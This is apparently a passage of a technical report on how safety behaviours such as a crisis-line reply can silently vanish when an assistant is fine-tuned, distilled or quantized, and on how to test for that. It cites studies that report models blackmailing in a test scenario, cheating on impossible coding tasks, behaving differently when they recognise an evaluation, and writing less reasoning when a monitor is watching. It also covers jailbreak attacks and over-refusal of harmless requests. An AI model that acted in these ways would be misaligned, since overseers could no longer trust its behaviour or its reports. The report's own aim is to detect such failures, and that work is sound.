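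When the crew that the charter favored was no longer the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second model, midtrained on documents about profit and then given the same fine-tuning, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples fitted both motives, so what each model learned from them depended on its midtraining documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, likewise found that identical fine-tuning led to different values depending on which model specification the midtraining documents described.

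The effect nearly disappeared when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The opposite change cut the second model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. Across three models, the mix of fine-tuning examples mattered more than large changes in the amount of midtraining.

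If the partner fine-tunes on 5,000 conversations, 2% is 100 of them. Real support records could easily contain 100 replies that ignore a customer's distress. The experiment doesn't show whether those replies would do as much damage, because it involved one narrow task and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. But removing such replies would be worthwhile even if the true threshold were much higher.

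Another experiment is closer to the case of the crisis reply, because its fine-tuning examples left out two of the charter's seven clauses entirely. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time with midtraining on the charter and 19% without it. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of the two clauses in the midtraining documents with general descriptions.

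They also invented a programming language, "Python 4", with rules such as ending each line with two semicolons. The midtraining documents covered eight rules, but the fine-tuning examples exercised only four. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size followed the other four less often. This is direct evidence that a rule learned from documents can fade during training on data that never exercises it, even when the data covers the same subject. Training on correct programs that don't use a rule may teach a model not to use it.

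The training method also mattered. In a Gemma model, supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments left a 34-point gap between the version with charter documents and one with unrelated documents. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignment left an 8-point gap, and both versions came to prefer the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then chose the cheapest crew.

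Other laboratories' results appear to conflict. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports training a model similar to o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents. The later training covered maths, coding and reasoning and contained no safety data. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model still chose better than one trained without the documents, though the gap was smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The documents made no clear difference on tests in which the model acted as an agent and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks. In most of the chat tests, documents about badly behaved AIs worked as well as documents about well-behaved ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model.

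Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had better results at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model on stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about the constitution that sets out Claude's intended character. The model's blackmail rate in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, so it exercised a closely related property.

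| Study | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | General assistant training, then multiple-choice questions and Python | Better choices on two-option questions |
| OpenAI | Maths, coding and reasoning, without safety data | Better choices on the same questions, no clear effect in agent tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Better behaviour in agent tests |
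| Baines and colleagues, crews | Assignments that fit both motives | Charter followed 90% of the time |
| Baines and colleagues, crews | The same, with 2% favouring the cheapest crew | Charter followed 13% of the time |
| Baines and colleagues, Python 4 | Code that exercises four of eight rules | The other four rules followed less often |

Differences in the later training data help explain why the results differ. The property lasted when those data exercised it or were compatible with it, and broke down when even a few examples contradicted it. Specific rules that the data didn't cover faded or were weak from the start. How closely the documents resembled the test also mattered. This complicates OpenAI's result, because the documents may never have taught the model how to behave as an agent, in which case the maths and coding training had no such behaviour to erase.

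Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of teaching the behaviour. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptations much like those in the test cut its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the best transcripts. Assistants are asked for advice far more often than they are threatened with replacement, so later training data are more likely to exercise a property learned from giving advice. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether this makes the property last longer.

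### Rewarding general traits

A developer can also reward a disposition directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. They wrote synthetic conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

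The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. When the 5% contained only health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A model trained on every field except health and science still improved on health and mental-health evaluations. Of these results, this is the closest to the crisis reply.

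The improvement depended on the reward. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked. The broadband company therefore can't expect its assistant to learn much from conversations about hardship or distress if the grader scores only whether the customer's request was met.

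The gain came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because on the questions that both models answered, the new model still scored higher in 19 of 20 evaluations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues use "persistently" in their title to mean that the model resists attempts to make it behave badly. In one test, they told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score on five health and mental-health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. In another, they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, and a general misalignment score, on which higher is better, fell by 0.36 in the comparison model and 0.08 in the new one. But the comparison model in this second test had not yet had any reinforcement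 learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some or all of the protection. The researchers acknowledge this and call for tests with longer fine-tuning.

Neither test shows that the traits would survive a long period of ordinary training. A model could resist a prompt that tells it to give dangerous advice and still lose its crisis reply over thousands of conversations about bills, which contain nothing to resist. The main experiment doesn't show that the traits would survive such training either, because the trait conversations stayed in the mix throughout. They were a form of replay, at about the same 5% share that preserved refusals in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. The study's new finding is that the 5% need not cover every behaviour the developer cares about.

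### Teaching harmlessness without showing harm

If general dispositions and specific refusals share enough of a model's weights, a developer should be able to strengthen refusals without showing the model any harmful requests. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Personality Alignment* with 66 short statements based on personality questionnaires. They trained the model to agree with desirable statements, such as those about cooperation and following rules, and to disagree with undesirable ones, such as those about malice or flattery.

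They used latent adversarial training, a method related to the one behind Tang and Yen's cautious and reckless teachers. Let h be the model's activations on a statement and y the correct answer. The method solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; h + δ, y) ]

where θ is the model's weights, L is the loss, and δ is a disturbance to the activations no larger than ε. The inner step finds the disturbance most likely to produce the wrong answer, and the outer step trains the model to answer correctly despite it. The whole run takes five to ten minutes.

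This training reduced Llama-3-8B's average failure rate from 6.9% to 2.6% on harmful requests from collections it had not trained on. The success rate of TAP, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request until the model complies, fell from 26% to 6%. When Le and colleagues reversed the answers, so that the model agreed with the bad traits, TAP's success rate rose to 38%. For Llama 2, the method reduced TAP's success rate only from 21% to 20%.

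The trained Llama 3 also refused 97.3% of a difficult set of harmless requests that look harmful. Le and colleagues present this as an improvement, because a model trained the same way on explicit refusals refused 99.6%, but both models are nearly useless on such requests. Much of the apparent harmlessness could be a general tendency to refuse.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) later got a better result with the same method in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained Qwen3-8B only to disagree with undesirable statements, such as "I insult people". Attacks almost never succeeded afterwards, but refusals of the harmless look-alikes rose from 53% to 66%. The original instructions to the model included a sample refusal, but attacks still succeeded only 4% of the time without it. In Mistral-7B, which had much weaker refusals to begin with,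 compliance with direct harmful requests fell from 79% to 33%, so the method can do more than stabilise refusals that are already strong.

It is less clear that the model is learning personality. Merzouk and colleagues also reduced attack success with reversed answers, shuffled answers or statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests, though these versions lost much more of their general ability. The result for reversed answers conflicts with Le and colleagues' finding that they made Llama 3 more vulnerable. However, the two groups used different models, and Merzouk and colleagues kept training each version until attacks rarely succeeded, so the reversed version may have needed more training. Some of the protection probably comes from the adversarial training itself, regardless of the statements' content.

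Even so, both papers show that text without any harmful requests can strengthen refusals, just as harmless instructions can weaken them. Training an assistant to disagree with "I am indifferent to the feelings of others" might make it kinder to a customer in crisis, but it would not teach it to give the number of a crisis line. The company needs examples of that specific reply, and could use general traits as a second layer. Neither group trained its models further on ordinary data. If 66 statements can change a model's refusals within minutes, a few hundred brisk replies about bills might change them back.

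## Testing for silent loss

None of these methods guarantees that the crisis reply will survive, so the broadband company has to test for it. The reply can disappear silently, while accuracy on billing questions, customer ratings and the training loss all hold steady.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Before the change, the company runs the original assistant on a fixed set of prompts and saves every answer, along with the system prompt, the chat template and the sampling settings. It should also save the probability the assistant assigned to the opening of a crisis reply, because that probability can drop substantially before any answer changes. The company must keep these prompts out of the training data, the replayed examples and the calibration set.

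The company should run the original model twice to measure how often its replies differ by chance. If the assistant gives the crisis reply to each prompt 95% of the time, two runs of the same model will differ on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of prompts. Only a higher rate of difference between the original and the changed model is evidence that the change had an effect.

The changed assistant then answers the same prompts under the same settings. The same graders mark both sets of answers without knowing which assistant wrote each one, and a person reads every pair whose marks differ. That reader can tell within minutes whether the failures have something in common, such as slang or a hint near the end of a long complaint.

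Finally, the company repeats the test on the exact file customers will use, again comparing it with the original assistant. If the company distils and fine-tunes the model, then rounds its weights to 4 bits, passing the test after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the rounded version would pass.

### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the company tries n independent prompts. As with crisis messages missing from a random sample, the chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−np). The company can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The boundary is where

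e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

If the model fails on none of n crisis prompts, the company can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below about 3/n. Establishing a limit of 1% therefore takes 300 prompts with no failures. Only 1 in 50,000 random messages is a crisis prompt, so collecting 300 from ordinary traffic would take about 15 million messages, or fifteen months.

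The company has to write or collect the prompts instead, so the limit applies only to prompts like those. All 300 prompts also have to be different. If the assistant always fails on one in a hundred phrasings, a set of 30 prompts has a 74% chance of containing none of them, however many times the company repeats each prompt.

Requiring zero failures is strict. A student with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, would still fail this test 78% of the time. The company can keep the same limit and allow one failure if it uses about 475 prompts, or two if it uses about 630. But it must fix the number of prompts in advance, because adding prompts until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

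Showing that the student is worse than the teacher takes more prompts. To detect a drop from 99% to 97% correct, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.03) / 0.02² ≈ 765

prompts. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. With 300 prompts per model, the chance would be only about 42%. Detecting a drop from 99% to 98% would take about 2,300.

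Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two models differ. If the change had no effect on average, each difference would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Six losses and no gains, or the reverse, would then have a probability of about 3%, so six losses with no gains are enough to reject chance. When every difference is a loss, about 390 shared prompts give the same power as 765 separate prompts per model. Sharing prompts does not reduce the number needed if the two models' failures are unrelated.

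The company also promised that the student's failure rate would be at most half a percentage point above the teacher's. The student can do worse overall only by failing on prompts that the teacher handled correctly. If there are no such losses in 600 prompts, the rule of 3/n limits their rate to 0.5%, which is enough to meet the promise.

### Averages that hide changes

Suppose a model refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful requests before compression and 970 afterwards. It may have started to comply with 30 requests it used to refuse and to refuse the 30 it used to answer. The two quantities are

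change in average = (gains − losses) / n = 0

share of answers changed = (gains + losses) / n = 6%

McNemar's test would not detect a change here either, because it checks whether losses outnumber gains. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* therefore reports the share of earlier refusals that turn into compliance. In this example, the share is 30 out of 970, or 3.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2% to 4.4%. It excludes requests that the model did not refuse earlier, so they cannot dilute the result.

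Quantization often changes individual answers in ways that cancel out in the overall accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted *flips*, answers that switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven standard tests, accuracy moved by 0–2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused almost no flips. Removing layers or pruning with Wanda also steadily increased flips while barely changing accuracy.

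A model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and most changes to a wrong answer produce another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain that gains and losses still balance because the model is less confident in its wrong answers, so small errors change them more easily. On a general knowledge test, the probabilities of Llama-2-70B's two most probable options differed by 0.76 on average when its answer was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

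Gains and losses are less likely to cancel out on crisis prompts. If the original assistant handles 99% of these prompts correctly, only the remaining 1% can improve, so any large loss must lower the average. The average is most misleading on a hard test set, where the original fails often and more prompts can improve.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 datasets. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall bias score did not change significantly. Responses flipped 10–20% of the time when the original model was very uncertain, but rarely when it was confident. The 4-bit versions changed four to six times as much as the 8-bit ones.

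Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually flipped less, but Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage to size. The largest model Hua and colleagues tested had 14 billion weights, compared with 70 billion for Dutta and colleagues, so they could have missed a benefit at larger sizes.

Since uncertain answers flip most, the company can use the original assistant's probabilities to choose test prompts. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) works this out for reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Let m be the gap between the scores of two answers and σ the typical size of the error from rounding. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the preference reverses with probability

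Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. This is about 16% when the gap equals σ and 2% when it is twice as large. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, 89–100% of the flips occurred where the gap was less than 2σ. In another test, one model reversed 2.68% of its decisions while its score fell by only 0.34 points.

The company should therefore include extra prompts on which the original model ranked the crisis reply only modestly ahead. It still needs prompts on which the lead was large, because when language models acted as judges, some flips occurred at gaps of three to five σ. For one model, the formula predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the observed rate was 37.6%.

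### When quality holds and refusals collapse

Many developers test a compressed model's general quality first and skip or reduce safety tests if it passes. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, from June 2026, checks that shortcut on six models from four families, none larger than about 7 billion weights, and 45 compressed versions of them. All 51 went through the same tests of quality (coherence and similarity to reference texts) and safety (refusals, truthfulness, bias and jailbreaks).

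The study calls a version a "hidden danger" if its quality score is no more than 2 points below the original's but its refusal rate has dropped by at least 10 points. Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it on quality. Seven of the nine were among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The table shows five of them.

| Version | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
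|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The smallest Llama's eight-point gain after compression is probably not a real improvement, because the score in the table measures similarity to a reference text and may reflect a change in style. A more demanding quality test might have flagged some of these versions. But none of the quality measures the study tried was a usable guide to safety, because each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others.

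The measured refusal rate also depended on how refusals were counted. For one Mistral version, searching for typical refusal phrases and using a judge model gave rates 65 percentage points apart. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten versions changed category. But both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes. The company has only 300 crisis prompts, so it can have people read every answer.

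The study also found a warning sign that is easy to check. Versions that lost refusals tended to open their answers in more varied ways. A score based on four features of these openings flagged all ten dangerous versions for full safety testing and put 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. But the researcher tuned the score on those same 45 versions, so for now it is better for deciding what to test first than what to skip.

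### Varying the prompts

A set of 300 similar prompts can miss a loss that appears only under some conditions. In Budathoki and colleagues' study, the student models complied with different shares of harmful requests with and without the chat template. In Nief and colleagues' study, the student showed its trait far less under an empty system prompt. The company should therefore vary the chat template and system prompt, as well as the language and length of the conversation. If the assistant uses tools for customers, the company should also test it while it is using them, because Goel and colleagues' models lost their discretion in such settings while their results on refusal tests hardly changed.

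Two templates, five languages and three lengths make 30 combinations, so 300 prompts leave only ten for each. If none of the ten fails, that rules out only failure rates above 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% in every combination would take 9,000 prompts, and lowering it to 5% would take 1,800, or 60 per combination. A reasonable compromise is to keep the 1% limit for the overall mix and use the 5% limit for each combination.

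Hua and colleagues' results are a good reason to look at groups separately. Quantization worsened bias by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved it by up to 14.1% for others, and these changes partly cancelled in the total. But looking at many groups produces false alarms. With 30 comparisons at the 5% level, one or two will look significant by chance. When Hua and colleagues corrected for this, the share of significant changes in overall bias scores fell from 17.8% to 11.4%. The company can retest any suspicious combination with new prompts.

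### Telling a suppressed property from an absent one

If the assistant has stopped giving the crisis reply, the company needs to know whether it still could. The company can find out by retraining a throwaway copy on a few crisis conversations, testing it after every few steps, and doing the same with a similar model that never learned the reply. If the company's copy learns much faster, most of what the reply needs is still in the weights and a short repair should work. If both learn at the same speed, the company should plan to teach the reply from scratch.

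Fast recovery has the opposite meaning for knowledge that a developer tried to remove, because it shows that the removal only hid the knowledge. This happened with Lee and colleagues' formerly bilingual student.

The other method is to read the activations, as Cao and colleagues did for harmful requests. If a classifier fitted to the original assistant's activations still separates crisis messages from ordinary complaints when applied to the new assistant's, the new assistant probably still detects the hint but no longer acts on it. This works for a compressed or fine-tuned copy. A distilled student with a different design needs a new classifier, which might succeed on almost any competent language model.

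Neither method can replace testing the model's replies. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports that the refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's in every quantized version examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

### Finding losses that nobody thought to test

All of this assumes the company knows which property to check. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that fixed evaluations can detect only what their designers meant them to measure. *Model diffing* is the search for differences between two models without specifying in advance what those differences might be. In the simplest version, both models answer the same varied prompts, and a third language model compares the answers and lists possible systematic differences. This method needs no access to the weights, and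 the study found it competitive with more elaborate ones. The company could start here, then test each proposed difference on new prompts. But if the prompts are all billing questions, the comparison is unlikely to reveal a missing crisis reply.

*Diff Mining* (2026) looks for traces in text unrelated to the changed behaviour. It runs the original and fine-tuned models over a general collection of text, records how their logits differ in each context, and condenses the differences into a short list of tokens. This would suit checking whether a model has lost its crisis reply. If fine-tuning has made words such as "helpline" even less likely after ordinary complaints, the answers to those complaints will look the same, but the logits will show the drop. However, the method is designed to reveal what fine-tuning taught a model, and a lost behaviour may leave a fainter trace.

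Other methods compare activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which people can interpret, such as "the speaker is distressed". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how to tell which features come from fine-tuning. Researchers train the autoencoder on the original model, then retrain it in stages: on the original model with the new data, on the fine-tuned model with the old data, and on the fine-tuned model with the new data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the fine-tuning. Without the other two stages, researchers could mistake a feature that merely reflects the subject of the new data for a change in the model.

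A distilled student often has a different design from its teacher, so the two models' activations don't correspond. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both models. The researchers modified it to find features that exist in only one of them. If the company found a feature for distress in the teacher but not in the student, it would have a reason to write more test prompts. The missing feature would not prove that the student had lost the crisis reply, because a student can represent distress in another way.

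### Models that recognise a test

A model can also pass because it recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. In 96% of the episodes of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

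A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. But comparing it with the original model doesn't remove the problem, since training can change how well a model recognises tests or how much its behaviour depends on what the grader favours. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied kept or broke a promise largely according to which choice it predicted the grader would favour. If the company's new assistant offers crisis help only in conversations that look like tests, it will match the original on every test prompt.

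Reading the model's reasoning is only a partial check. *凤凰网科技* also reports that OpenAI's agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A model could therefore take the possibility of a test into account without writing it down.

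The company's best defence is to make its test prompts hard to distinguish from real messages. It can copy real billing conversations, remove personal details, add a hint of suicidal thoughts, and keep the production system prompt. It can then mix these with unaltered conversations, ask the assistant to pick out the tests, and rewrite the ones the assistant identifies.

Testing should also include checking conversations after release. A million messages a month contain only about twenty crises, so a rise in failures from 1% to 3% could take years to detect. But if the model has stopped giving the crisis reply altogether, the first month's conversations will show it, provided that somebody finds the twenty crises among a detector's many false alarms.

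### Who has to test a derived model

A *system card* is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. It is useful for a derived model only if it identifies which version was tested for each result. Before relying on a card, the company should check which file, template and settings the developer used, and run its own test where its assistant differs from that setup.

In the European Union, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules apply to new models from August 2025, and enforcement starts in August 2026.

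Under the Code, a developer must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for the risks being acceptable. One example is a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, "such as through further post-training". If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The measure's list of examples leaves room for distillation and quantization, though it names neither. But a developer who hasn't tested for a silent loss may see no grounds for an update.

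The Code also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Such a model needs no outside evaluators, and its developer need not publish a summary of its report. A model qualifies if its developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, if it scores no higher than the earlier model on lightweight benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and if it has no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

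These benchmarks appear to measure capability, since the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capabilities. A compressed or distilled model usually scores slightly lower than the original, so it will often meet the second condition. Lost refusals would fall under the third condition, which lists safety mitigations and tendencies among the relevant differences. But they are not a *known* difference until somebody tests for them, so a developer could in good faith exempt a model that has stopped refusing. Requiring developers to compare the two models' refusals directly would close this gap with little extra work. The Code already lists adequate sample sizes and statistical power among the features of a sound evaluation.

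None of this is likely to cover the broadband company's assistant. The Code's four specified risks are mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also mentions public mental health as something developers should consider, but a lost crisis reply in a billing assistant would hardly count as a systemic risk. In practice, only whoever makes the last change can test the finished model. If that is a partner who licenses the assistant, the company should supply the crisis prompts and the original model's answers, and keep a second set of prompts to itself in case the partner trains on the first.
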